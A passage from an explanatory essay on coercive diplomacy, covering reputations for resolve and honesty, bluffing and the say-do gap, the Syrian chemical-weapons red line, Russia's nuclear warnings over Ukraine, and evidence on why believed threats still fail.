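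A record can also affect a crisis through what each side thinks the other believes. Suppose A has stood firm in the past and B concludes that A is resolved, which makes B less willing to resist. If A realises this, it becomes more willing to press on, which gives B still more reason to give way. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, a survey experiment on quasi-elites, attributes a large part of the effect of reputation to this kind of reasoning. A leader who thinks the past is irrelevant may therefore still have to take it into account if he believes his opponent thinks it matters.

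### Leaders and states

A country can repair its record by replacing its leader only if the reputation is his and not the state's, since a successor inherits the state's reputation. Renshon and colleagues found both kinds of reputation. In the abstract experiment, a record made under an earlier leader still moved estimates by 35 points, and the effect was larger when the same leader was still in power. That increase was greater when the leader had more control over policy, as one would expect if observers ask who made the decision. By the same reasoning, a dictator's record should be more personal than that of a president who has to win over a legislature.

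In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's historical data, a country that had backed down was just as likely to face a challenge after the leader responsible had left office as while he remained. Danielle Lupton's 2020 book *Reputation for Resolve* comes closer to the opposite view. In an experiment in the chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, participants judged a new leader's resolve independently of what his predecessor had done.

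Lupton finds that the state's past actions and its declared interest in the issue also influenced how participants interpreted what a new leader said and did. In another chapter, *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, she reports that participants judge a leader's later behaviour against the expectations set by his early statements, and that first impressions persist. On this account, a leader who gives way in his first crisis loses more credibility than one who does so after years of firmness.

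Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic choices can also shape his reputation abroad, perhaps as much as his past foreign policy does. If so, data sets built only from international disputes omit part of the record that opponents see, especially for new leaders who have not yet faced a foreign crisis.

### Where the disagreement is real

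Some of the dispute is about words. To Mercer, a reputation is a judgement of character that observers carry from one situation to another. Renshon and colleagues count any belief about a trait or tendency that draws on past behaviour. An Argentine official who inferred from Rhodesia that Britain cared little for its remaining colonies had learned about British interests in Press's vocabulary and about British reputation in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's. He would have advised the same policy under either name. (A reputation for honesty, meaning that an actor does what it says, is separate again, because a state can earn it by keeping a promise to hold back.)

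In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a sceptic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accepted that a state's "reputation" probably influences potential adversaries, if the word just means its record of past behaviour, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves found that the lessons of a retreat weaken as the next dispute becomes less similar, which gives little support to intervening in a distant and unrelated conflict for the sake of credibility.

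Press and Mercer say that an adversary's retreat does not invite new challenges, but the best statistical evidence indicates that it does. Lupton's experiment and the historical data also support different answers about how much of a state's record a new leader inherits. Changing the definitions would not settle either disagreement.

Even a government that accepts the statistical result must still decide whether its reputation is worth fighting for. In the two-step game, punishing a challenge leaves the unresolved defender with a payoff 20 lower than letting it pass, and each later challenge that succeeds lowers its payoff by 30. Suppose that a retreat doubles the yearly chance of a challenge at first, and that this effect fades evenly over ten years. If the usual chance is 5 per cent a year, the retreat leads to about 0.28 extra challenges over the decade, a loss of about 8, and the defender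 does better to give way. If the usual chance is 20 per cent, it leads to 1.1 extra challenges, a loss of 33, and fighting is worthwhile. The break-even point is about 12 per cent a year. A country with many rivals and similar disputes pending may well be above it, while one that rarely faces challenges can lose some of its reputation and still be better off than if it had fought.

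## When actions fall short of threats, or go beyond them

When a government threatens to fight and then retreats, giving way suggests that it cares little about the issue, and breaking its word suggests that its next statement may also be false. The say-do gap is the difference between the action an actor announced and the action it took. An actor undershoots when it acts less severely than it announced, and overshoots when it acts more severely.

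An escalation ladder, a ranked list of actions from concession to all-out war, can measure the gap between a threat and the action that follows. If sanctions are on the third rung, an air strike on the sixth and an invasion on the ninth, a government that threatens an air strike undershoots by three rungs if it imposes sanctions instead and overshoots by three if it invades. If it did both in successive crises, its average gap would be zero even though neither action matched the threat, so a measure of honesty has to count the size of each gap and ignore its direction. Diplomats rarely state their threats as rungs, so exact measurement is possible mainly in simulations, such as the nuclear crises between language models discussed later.

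A conditional threat includes an assurance that the target won't be hurt if it complies, so the gap between threat and action depends on what the target does. If the target complies and the threatener leaves it alone, there is no gap even if the threat was a bluff, so a bluffer that is never defied can keep a perfect record. If the target complies and the threatener hurts it anyway, the threatener has gone beyond its threat and broken its assurance.

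### Reliability and menace

Reliability is how well an actor's words predict its actions. Menace is the harm that others expect from it. An actor can have one without the other, as the four defenders below show. Each faces the challenger from the two-step game. The challenger knows the defender's record and refrains if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.4.

| What the defender says and does | Words match actions | Chance of punishment | Deters? |
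|---|---|---|---|
| Announces restraint, never punishes | Always | 0 | No |
| Threatens, always punishes | Always | 1 | Yes |
| Threatens, punishes half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | Yes |
| Announces restraint, punishes half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | Yes |

The defender that announces restraint and practises it is completely believable but deters nobody. The defender that carries out half its threats is much less reliable, but it deters every challenge because its 0.5 probability of following through is above the 0.4 needed for deterrence.

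That unreliable defender would even do worse if it became honest. If it threatened only when it meant to fight, challengers would believe it completely in half its disputes and ignore it in the other half. Honesty would help if challengers backed down only when they thought the chance of a fight was at least 0.6, because sincere threats would then be too rare to make the bluffs plausible, and indiscriminate threats would deter nobody.

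### How bluffs devalue threats

Take again the challenger that sees a 0.3 chance that the defender is resolved. A resolved defender always makes a threat, and an unresolved one does so with probability b, its bluffing rate. After hearing a threat, the challenger's belief that the defender is resolved is, by Bayes' rule,

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b).

At a bluffing rate of 0.2, 30 resolved defenders and 14 bluffers out of every hundred defenders make threats, so the challenger's belief that a threatening defender is resolved rises to 30/44, or 0.68, and the threat deters. At a rate of 0.9, there are 63 bluffers, the belief is 30/93, or 0.32, and the threat doesn't deter. The threat stops working once the bluffing rate passes about 0.64. A resolved defender's threat then fails just as a bluffer's does, because the challenger can't tell them apart.

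The challenger seldom knows the bluffing rate and has to infer it from experience. Suppose it thinks this defender's rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. Suppose also that the defender has a 0.3 chance of being resolved in each dispute, independent of the others, so only its bluffing rate carries over. The table gives the challenger's beliefs after one earlier dispute.

| What the challenger saw last time | Expected bluffing rate | Belief in resolve after the next threat |
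|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| A threat, then punishment | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| A threat, then retreat | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| A concession without a threat | 0.28 | 0.61 |

One exposed bluff is enough to lower the next threat's credibility below 0.4. In this example, carrying out a threat does not improve the defender's reputation for honesty, because a resolved defender would have threatened and fought whether or not it bluffs when unresolved. Conceding openly helps that reputation most, because the defender could have bluffed and did not.

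A reputation for resolve would require the opposite, since a concession also suggests weakness. The example excludes that effect by assuming that the defender's resolve in one dispute is unrelated to its resolve in another. If some resolve carries over, a concession lowers the challenger's starting belief that the defender is resolved, and the next threat deters only if that belief stays above about 0.16. A government that has conceded quietly may therefore be more believable when it does make a threat, provided its opponents do not conclude that it never fights.

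### A reputation for honesty

The political scientist Anne Sartori bases a theory of diplomacy on this kind of restraint in her 2005 book *Deterrence by Diplomacy*. She argues that states usually use diplomacy honestly because a reputation for honesty helps them settle later disputes without force. They sometimes concede when a bluff might have succeeded. Opponents then believe a state on the issues it cares about most, so over time it prevails on those issues in exchange for giving way on lesser ones.

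Sartori's earlier article, *The Might of the Pen* (2003), models this as an endlessly repeated game. The messages are cheap talk, but a state caught bluffing becomes less able to communicate for a while and less likely to get what it wants. This is compatible with Fearon's finding that cheap talk changes nothing in a single crisis, because the harm to the bluffer comes in later disputes, when it tells the truth and other states don't believe it.

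How strongly that loss deters bluffing depends on how often opponents call a bluff. In the earlier comparison of signals, an unresolved defender valued its territory at 30, and one challenger in five attacked even a defender that was certain to fight. An unresolved defender whose threats are believed therefore gains 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average by bluffing, with a one-in-five chance of being exposed.

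Once exposed, a bluffer can't deter anyone, even when it is resolved. It then gets 20 from fighting instead of an average of 68 (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), a loss of 48. It is resolved in three disputes out of ten, so it loses an average of 14.4 per dispute. The chance of exposure is one in five, so the expected loss from bluffing is 2.88 for each dispute in which opponents would disbelieve an exposed bluffer. Honesty is the better policy only if the disbelief lasts at least nine disputes. If two challengers in five were willing to attack, five disputes would be enough.

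Governments still bluff sometimes, especially when opponents rarely test their threats. A leader about to leave office also has less reason to protect a record of carrying out threats. An opponent may not be able to tell a bluff from a sincere threat that the government later reconsidered, and may forgive both.

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) ask whether the record belongs to the country or to its leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens can restore their country's credibility by replacing someone caught bluffing. This gives them a practical reason to punish a broken threat, which the theory of audience costs had lacked. A leader who expects to lose office for bluffing has more reason to be honest, so Guisinger and Smith predict that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home. The evidence reviewed earlier gives this prediction little support. Democracies'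 compellent threats succeeded no more often than those of other states, and researchers disagree about whether a new leader starts with a clean record.

American practice fits the idea that governments avoid being caught bluffing. The sceptic writing in War on the Rocks found that the United States followed through whenever a target refused an explicit compellent threat. But an honest record guarantees little, since those targets refused anyway. The finding also can't be used to count the threats Washington decided against making because it was unwilling to carry them out, and Sartori's theory would expect most of the effect to be in those decisions.

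### Doing more than announced

Punishing more harshly than threatened demonstrates resolve, but too late to deter the target. Suppose the challenger stands to gain 40 if unpunished, puts the chance of punishment at 0.6, and has been threatened with a loss of 20. It expects to gain 4 by acting (0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20), so it acts. But the defender had intended to inflict a loss of 60. With an accurate warning, the challenger would have expected to lose 20 (0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 60) and refrained, and the defender would not have had to punish it.

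American policy towards Korea in 1950 is an example of action that went beyond threats. In a January speech, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. When the North invaded in June, Truman sent troops. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin and Kim Il Sung, but Washington had not clearly threatened to intervene.

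After an actor does more than it threatened, opponents treat its announcements as minimums, which can make its later threats more effective. A challenger that hears a threat of 20 and thinks it equally likely to mean 20 or 60 will prepare for an average of 40. The probability it must assign to the threat being carried out before it is deterred then falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

But opponents also stop trusting the actor's promises of restraint. Suppose the challenger expects a punishment of 60 with probability 0.6 if it acts, and so expects to lose 20 by acting. If it also sees a 0.3 chance of the same punishment when it complies, it expects to lose 18 by complying, so the threat gives it almost no reason to comply. The target also stops believing announcements that a strike will be limited, so it may prepare for a larger attack or try to strike first. A government planning a surprise attack may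 accept these consequences because it is trying to deceive its opponent rather than warn it.

### Vague threats

A government that promises "appropriate measures" has not said what it will do, so nobody can measure how far its actions fall short of the threat. The Eisenhower administration, for example, said it would respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Leaders use such language partly to keep their options open. Snyder and Diesing, whose study Snyder and Borghard draw on, also thought vague language could make it easier for the target to back down, because naming a military punishment can put the target's honour at stake.

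A vague threat makes a retreat easier to explain. The threatener can say that the opponent's action was not the kind it had warned about, or that the opponent made up for it with a concession elsewhere. It can present a step that involves little sacrifice, such as an Olympic boycott, as the punishment it promised. It can also promise to respond later, for instance by raising its defence budget. These explanations are more convincing if the opponent helps the threatener save face.

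The same loopholes weaken the threat. Suppose "appropriate measures" could mean sanctions, which would still leave the challenger 30 better off than if it had not acted, or an air strike, which would leave it 60 worse off. The challenger refrains only if it puts the chance of a strike above one in three. If it puts the chance at one in five, it expects to gain 12 and acts. A vague threat therefore works best on opponents who already expect a severe response, and works badly on those who expect a mild one, whom the threatener most needs to persuade.

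If a threat is vague about which actions will trigger it, the target may cross the line by accident, or take a series of small steps to find out where the line is. The threatener then has to decide at each step whether its warning applies.

### The red line in Syria

A vague threat can still create a public gap between words and actions, because other people fill in the missing detail. Barack Obama's red line of August 2012 covered both the movement and the use of chemical weapons in Syria. He spoke of "enormous consequences" and said his calculations would change, but he did not promise to use force. Most observers still understood this as a threat of military action. According to *Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton, 2016), the United States failed to respond to 11 chemical attacks by the Syrian military before 21 August 2013, when sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near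 Damascus.

While Congress was considering Obama's request to authorise air strikes, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea and persuaded Assad to agree. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States did not strike.

Obama's critics saw this as a broken threat. The Monkey Cage's *Threats and Credibility* (2013) noted that many of them cited lost American credibility as a consequence of his earlier inaction. Singh's *Red Line Revisited* (2016) reports that Obama later said he was "very proud" of the decision not to strike, and that his officials credited the threat of force with persuading Assad to ship out much of his arsenal. Singh also reports that Philip Gordon, Obama's former Middle East adviser, thought the United States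 should have struck.

Backing down can weaken the threat itself, the same opponent's belief in other threats, or the beliefs of third parties, and the evidence from Syria differs for each. The red line itself plausibly lost force. Assad's forces used chemical weapons on a small scale, went unpunished, and then used them on a large scale, as one would expect if they were testing the line. But Obama's original remark had mentioned "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, so the Syrian government may have thought that small attacks fell below the threshold. It may also have wanted to clear the Damascus suburbs badly enough to accept the risk.

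The demand to disarm succeeded within weeks, which suggests that those unanswered attacks had not destroyed Assad's belief in American threats generally. The Washington Institute wrote at the time that the prospect of an American operation, "however vague", had prompted the Russian and Syrian offer. Harvey and Mitton argue that the American record also mattered. They say a credible threat needs a clear definition of the forbidden behaviour, a commitment, the capability to act and demonstrated resolve. In their view, the United States had demonstrated that resolve in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq, and Assad and Vladimir Putin concluded that the risk of an air campaign was too high.

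The record of those wars can't by itself explain why deterrence failed on 21 August but compellence succeeded in September, because the record was the same both times. The visible preparations after the attack are a better explanation. The United States moved warships to the eastern Mediterranean, and a Senate committee voted to authorise strikes for up to 90 days. Harvey and Mitton make the related argument that a failure of deterrence can give the defender a chance to demonstrate its resolve.

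Assad could also have chosen to disarm while thinking a strike unlikely. If he valued keeping his arsenal at 10 and being struck at -30, disarming was the better choice as long as he put the probability of a strike above 0.25. The threat's success is therefore little evidence of how credible it was, except that he did not dismiss it.

*Coercing Syria on chemical weapons* (Moran, Bowen and Knopf, 2025) examines the case under Obama and Trump. Theorists usually expect compellence to be harder than deterrence because the target has to yield in public. "In Syria, exactly the opposite happened," Jeffrey Knopf told Middlebury's Sierra Abukins. An earlier article by the three, *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, described the disarmament as a partial success.

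Later events support the word "partial". Harvey and Mitton wrote in 2016 that Syria was continuing to comply with its obligations, but in April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Donald Trump responded within days by ordering a strike with 59 cruise missiles on a Syrian air base. A year later Syrian forces used chlorine in Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

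Trump's first missile strikes may have reduced the number of attacks between Khan Shaykhun and Douma, but they did not prevent the attack on Douma. This suggests that Obama's earlier decision not to strike was not the main reason for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. No attack on the scale of Douma is known to have followed the second strikes, but by then the government had regained most of the territory around the capital and had less use for chemical weapons.

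### Russia's nuclear warnings over Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert, but American officials reported no significant change in their posture. In September he announced that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and added, "This is not a bluff." He then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Ukraine recaptured the town of Lyman in one of them the next day and the city of Kherson in another six weeks later, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

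Many supporters of Ukraine have read this record as a series of exposed bluffs. Western governments sent rocket artillery in 2022, promised modern tanks in early 2023 and delivered F-16 fighters in 2024. Officials had worried that each step might provoke Russia, but the escalation they feared did not come. On this view, the West learned that Russia often bluffed, and its main mistake was learning this so slowly.

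The opposing view is that Putin's warnings worked where they mattered most. NATO countries refused to send their own combat forces or enforce a no-fly zone, and Joe Biden explained that he wanted to avoid a third world war. The United States at first withheld missiles that could reach far into Russia. Putin's word "interfere" could mean either joining the fighting or arming Ukraine. Nobody met his condition if it meant joining the fighting, so he had no threat to carry out. If it meant arming Ukraine, his actions fell short of his threat many times.

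Neither reading is easy to prove. NATO might have stayed out of a war with a nuclear power even if Putin had said nothing, in which case his arsenal deterred it and his words added little. The slow delivery of weapons also had other causes, including small stocks and the time needed to train crews. The other reading is hard to prove because each Western step was small enough that Russia was unlikely to answer it with nuclear weapons. A series of such steps without nuclear retaliation shows that Russia's real threshold lies further on, but not that it has none. This is the "salami tactics" problem again, with the West as the side advancing in small steps.

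The episodes after September 2022 are the best evidence of whether unfulfilled warnings destroyed Western belief in later ones. By then Putin had been making nuclear threats for seven months without acting on them. Yet in October, Biden said that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban Missile Crisis. CIA director William Burns said two years later that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons that autumn. American fears rose when Russian forces were in danger of collapse, which fits Press's argument that leaders judge a threat by present interests more than by past behaviour.

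Foreign pressure makes it harder to tell why Putin did not use a nuclear weapon. Washington warned Moscow privately and publicly of catastrophic consequences, and China and India expressed disapproval. Putin may have been bluffing, or he may have considered using a nuclear weapon and decided that the consequences would be too severe. An observer who thinks the second explanation is likely should discount his next threat less than one who is sure he was bluffing, particularly if the next crisis might come without the same pressure.

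Moscow acted as though its warnings needed reinforcement. In September 2024 Putin said that if the West permitted long-range strikes into Russia, NATO countries would be at war with it. Washington gave permission in November. Russia responded by formally widening the conditions for nuclear use in its doctrine and by firing a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro. This fell far short of war with NATO, but it allowed Moscow to say that it had answered.

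Russia's nuclear threats were tested again in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Russian doctrine allows for nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. Its defenders could reasonably say that the condition had not been met, since its land- and sea-based missiles were untouched. Other governments can therefore learn more from the episode about how Russia interprets its doctrine than about whether it would act on that doctrine.

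### What other governments conclude

The fear in 2013 was mainly about how third parties would react. RUSI's *Syria and Obama's 'Credibility Spiral'* argued that American power rests partly on a perception of resolve, so failing to act would make Obama look weak. The political scientist Daniel Byman wrote that inaction would lead others, especially Iran, to question American red lines. Duck of Minerva replied that the United States uses force several times as often as other countries, and asked whether one unfulfilled threat would make it look weak. This is a sound point about resolve, since one retreat should count for little against a long record of fighting. It is less persuasive about honesty, because a state that often uses force can also bluff frequently.

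Russia seized Crimea six months after the Syrian deal, and some critics blamed Obama's failure to enforce his red line. The timing fits that explanation, but Ukraine's pro-Russian president had fallen a few days earlier, which gave Moscow a reason to act whatever it thought of Obama. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and American troops were fighting in two countries. The sceptic in War on the Rocks says there is direct evidence that Putin thought the decision not to strike Syria was prudent, not a sign that Obama was weak. This counts against the critics, although Putin had helped arrange the settlement and had reason to praise it.

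Saddam Hussein left clearer evidence that a leader can learn from American behaviour towards others. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, also in War on the Rocks, quote him on the American withdrawal from Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983. He concluded from that withdrawal, the one from Somalia and American reluctance to risk casualties in Kosovo that the United States would not accept heavy losses to overthrow him. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and overthrew him.

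NATO threatened to bomb Serbia over Kosovo and then did so for 78 days, so its actions matched its threat. Saddam still inferred that the Americans lacked resolve, based on how they fought and what they seemed unwilling to suffer. Governments watching Ukraine may likewise care less about whether Putin kept his word than about NATO staying out of the fighting, and some may conclude that nuclear weapons are worth having.

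## Why a believed threat can still fail

NATO's threat to bomb Serbia over Kosovo had already failed when the bombing began in 1999, because Slobodan Milošević had refused to withdraw his troops. He may have doubted that NATO would bomb, or he may have expected it and preferred it to giving way. A threat needs some credibility to work, but a target that fully expects punishment may still have reasons to refuse.

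### How often compellent threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. The dataset excludes threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and terrorists, and demands that the target accept what the threatener had already seized. It includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the target may not have been able to tell at the time.

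He counts a threat as successful if the target voluntarily complies with the main substance of the demand, which happened in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Partial compliance counts as failure, and so does a result that the threatener later imposed by force, as the United States and its allies did when they expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991.

| Circumstances | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
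| All cases | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Threatener had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener had the smaller military budget | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other nuclear balances | 177 | 45.8% |

Only six of the 87 successful threats came without a show of force, which suggests that credibility matters a great deal. Yet half the threats that a government backed with mobilisation or manoeuvres still failed. These raw comparisons don't account for differences in what the threateners demanded. A weak state may threaten a stronger one only when its chances are unusually good, while a strong state can risk a threat when its chances are worse.

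Deterrent threats seem to succeed somewhat more often. Sechser cites Huth's estimate that threats to protect another state work about 59 per cent of the time, and Danilovic's estimate of 50 per cent for such threats among great powers. He treats the comparison as tentative because governments make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. In some apparent successes, the opponent may also never have intended to attack.

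### When the target doubts the assurance

The threshold g / (g + c) assumed that a target that complies is left alone. Suppose instead that the target sees a probability q of suffering the same punishment even if it complies. Complying now brings −qc on average instead of 0, while defiance still brings (1 − p)g − pc. The target complies when the first figure is larger, which rearranges to

p > (g + qc) / (g + c).

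With g = 40 and c = 60, raising q, the chance of punishment after compliance, from 0 to 0.1 raises the required belief from 0.40 to 0.46, and raising q to 0.5 raises it to 0.70. Each ten-point increase in q adds six points to the required belief. A step that makes the threat ten points more believable therefore backfires if it also raises q by more than about 17 points.

Threatening a heavier punishment also helps less when the target doubts the assurance. With complete trust, raising the punishment from 60 to 360 cuts the required belief from 0.4 to 0.1. With q at 0.1, the same increase lowers it only to 0.19, and no punishment, however large, can bring it below q.

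Only severe doubt about the assurance can defeat a threat that the target is almost sure of. If p is 0.95, the target in this example complies unless q is above about 0.92. But complying often leaves the target weaker. If a government that gives up its weapons would lose 120 in a later attack instead of 60, it will refuse once q passes one half, even if the threat is certain.

### Why menace weakens the promise

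Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. The steps a government takes to prove that it will hurt the target can also suggest that it will do so whatever the target does. A state trying to calm a rival can say that it means no harm, but as the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains, a state making a threat can't, because it needs the target to believe both that the threat is real and that it depends on the target's behaviour.

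Military strength is one source of the dilemma. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, which gives it more reason to carry out its threat, but also more to gain from threatening again after the target complies. Violence can have a similar effect. Max Abrahms argued in 2013 that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so governments doubt that terrorists would stop even if they got what they demanded.

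Deterrence suffers less from this problem. A state making a deterrent threat is already holding back and promises only to continue, whereas a compellent threat requires the target to give something up before it knows whether the threatening state will keep its promise.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the effect of strength in a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. In the scenario, set in 2025, China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the scenario interpreted this as a threat of provocations against nearby American forces.

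The text randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam dividing the Paracel Islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents, asked to think as policy advisers, estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and if it gave in. They then recommended a response. The table gives the average changes, on five-point scales for the two beliefs and a four-point scale for willingness to resist.

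| Change in the scenario | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No significant change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

A record of restraint made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist and did not make the threat less believable. Military superiority strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the assurance, so on balance it helped China. Cebul and colleagues note that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so superiority had plenty of room to raise that estimate. They suggest that extra power might backfire where the target already believes the threat, but their experiment did not test this.

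### Disarmament and the fear of punishment

Most of the evidence from crises comes from disputes over weapons programmes. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly examines attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and argues that such attempts often fail because the target expects to be punished even if it complies.

Iraq clearly feared that it would be attacked even if it complied, but it is less clear that this fear caused its defiance. During the weapons inspections after the first Gulf War, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained that his country had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not. In 2003 Jervis criticised the Bush administration for refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. Saddam therefore had little to gain by complying. But Cebul and colleagues also cite evidence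 that he expected other powers to restrain the United States, so he may have been defiant partly because he did not believe the threat.

According to Cebul and colleagues, before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he asked Washington several times to promise not to seek his overthrow. Washington gave him that promise, which Saddam never got. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, arguably breaking its word. This gives other governments facing a demand to disarm a reason to put q higher than Gaddafi did.

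The problem should be worst when the demand is for disarmament, because the target gives up what might protect it later. Assurances matter more in some disputes than in others. In Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful because they can win a better settlement, but assurances are necessary only when there would be a war without them.

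### When refusing is worth the punishment

The c in the formula is a net loss, the harm from the punishment minus whatever the target still gains from defiance. Suppose air strikes would do 30 units of damage but leave the target holding territory it values at 40. The target is then 10 units better off refusing, even if it is certain that the strikes will come. Refusing is especially likely to be the better option when a ruler would lose power by complying. In Sechser's data, 23 of the 210 threats included a demand for a change of leadership.

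A target may also refuse a small demand because it expects larger ones to follow. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this to help explain why strong states' threats so often fail. Giving in would damage the target's reputation for resolve, and the threatener could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much targets worry about their reputation, and so offer too little.

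Suppose that yielding makes each of three later demands 50 percentage points more likely, and that each demand would take something the target values at 40. Yielding now adds 60 to the target's expected later losses, as much as it would lose from the punishment. The target then has no reason to comply, even if it believes the threat completely.

Sechser illustrates this with the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted Finnish territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. The Finns refused, fought the Soviet army from November 1939 to March 1940, and lost more land than Stalin had asked for. In hindsight, it seems Finland would have lost less by complying, but only if Stalin had stopped at those demands. The Baltic states accepted Soviet bases in 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year.

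Cebul and colleagues agree with Sechser that targets fear further demands, but disagree about what a target hopes to achieve by refusing. Sechser argues that the target fights to discourage the next demand. Cebul and colleagues argue that it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. Sechser's explanation implies that a strong state should offer better terms, while theirs implies that it should first build a record of keeping its bargains.

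The two accounts are hard to tell apart using historical data. Sechser reported in 2016 that targets are more likely to resist a neighbour, a state that has attacked them before, or one that can project power over long distances. All three make further demands more likely under either account. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that yielding more than doubles the chance of a new challenge. This favours Sechser's account, since it suggests that a target's response influences what happens next.

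### Whether nuclear weapons help

Nuclear weapons allow a state to threaten enormous punishment, but scholars disagree about whether this helps it get its way. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that these weapons are useful for deterrence but not for compellence. Matthew Kroenig argues that the side with nuclear superiority is more likely to prevail in a crisis between nuclear powers.

In Sechser's data, nuclear states made 33 compellent threats against states without nuclear weapons, and six succeeded. About 15 would have succeeded at the success rate of all the other threats. The six were Soviet threats to France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and American threats to the Dominican Republic in 1961 and to Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Only the threat to France, made during the Suez crisis, plausibly involved nuclear weapons, and American financial pressure on Britain was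 helping to end the Suez operation anyway.

A critic in Duck of Minerva replied that the same data lead to absurd conclusions. They seem to show that threats work better against nuclear states than against non-nuclear ones, and that a state is more successful at coercion the less conventional power it has relative to its opponent.

Strong states may attempt harder things, which is a good reason not to treat the percentages as measures of cause and effect. It is a weaker reason to doubt the data themselves, because Goliath's curse explains how strength could sometimes be a handicap.

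The two sides also count different things. In Sechser's 2011 comparison, a state has a nuclear advantage only if its opponent has no nuclear weapons, so the Cuban Missile Crisis appears as a contest between equals, although the United States had many more warheads. In Kroenig's approach, arsenal size matters, so the crisis is an example of US superiority. A state can also "win" a crisis by resisting a demand, which is deterrence. Superiority could help a state win in this way even if nuclear weapons rarely make others give things up.

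### Provocation

Threats and attacks can make a target more determined to resist. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this provocation and attribute it mainly to the target's concern for reputation and honour. Giving in after someone has threatened or hurt you is more humiliating than making the same concession freely.

Researchers showed Americans a scenario in which American and Chinese military planes confronted each other over the East China Sea. In the control group, 40 per cent were willing to use force to back up American claims, compared with 64 per cent of those who read about an attack on the American military. An attack might have this effect simply by revealing that China was more aggressive than people had thought, so the researchers added a comparison in which chance decided whether planes flying dangerously close together just missed each other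 or collided, killing the American pilot.

The collision revealed little about China's intentions, but respondents who read about it preferred more escalation and accepted higher economic costs than those who read about the near miss. A version in which the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol did not make respondents more resolved. The pilot's death in the collision therefore seems to have mattered because it happened during a confrontation.

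None of these versions tested a verbal threat on its own, so the experiment is better evidence about limited violence than about verbal threats. For verbal threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on history, such as the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, when French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats and the American public was furious and supported a stronger military. The researchers suggest that the risk of provocation helps explain why governments usually make threats indirectly.

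Leaders can also make it harder for themselves to back down by publicising an insult. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence from China that leaders who draw attention to foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough.

A threat may become more believable because it is provocative. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024) reach this result in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, using a model where a threatener's signals increase the target's resolve. The result makes sense in terms of costly signals, since an irresolute government has more to lose by angering an opponent it doesn't want to fight. The target can then be more certain that the threat is sincere but less willing to give in.

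### Striking first

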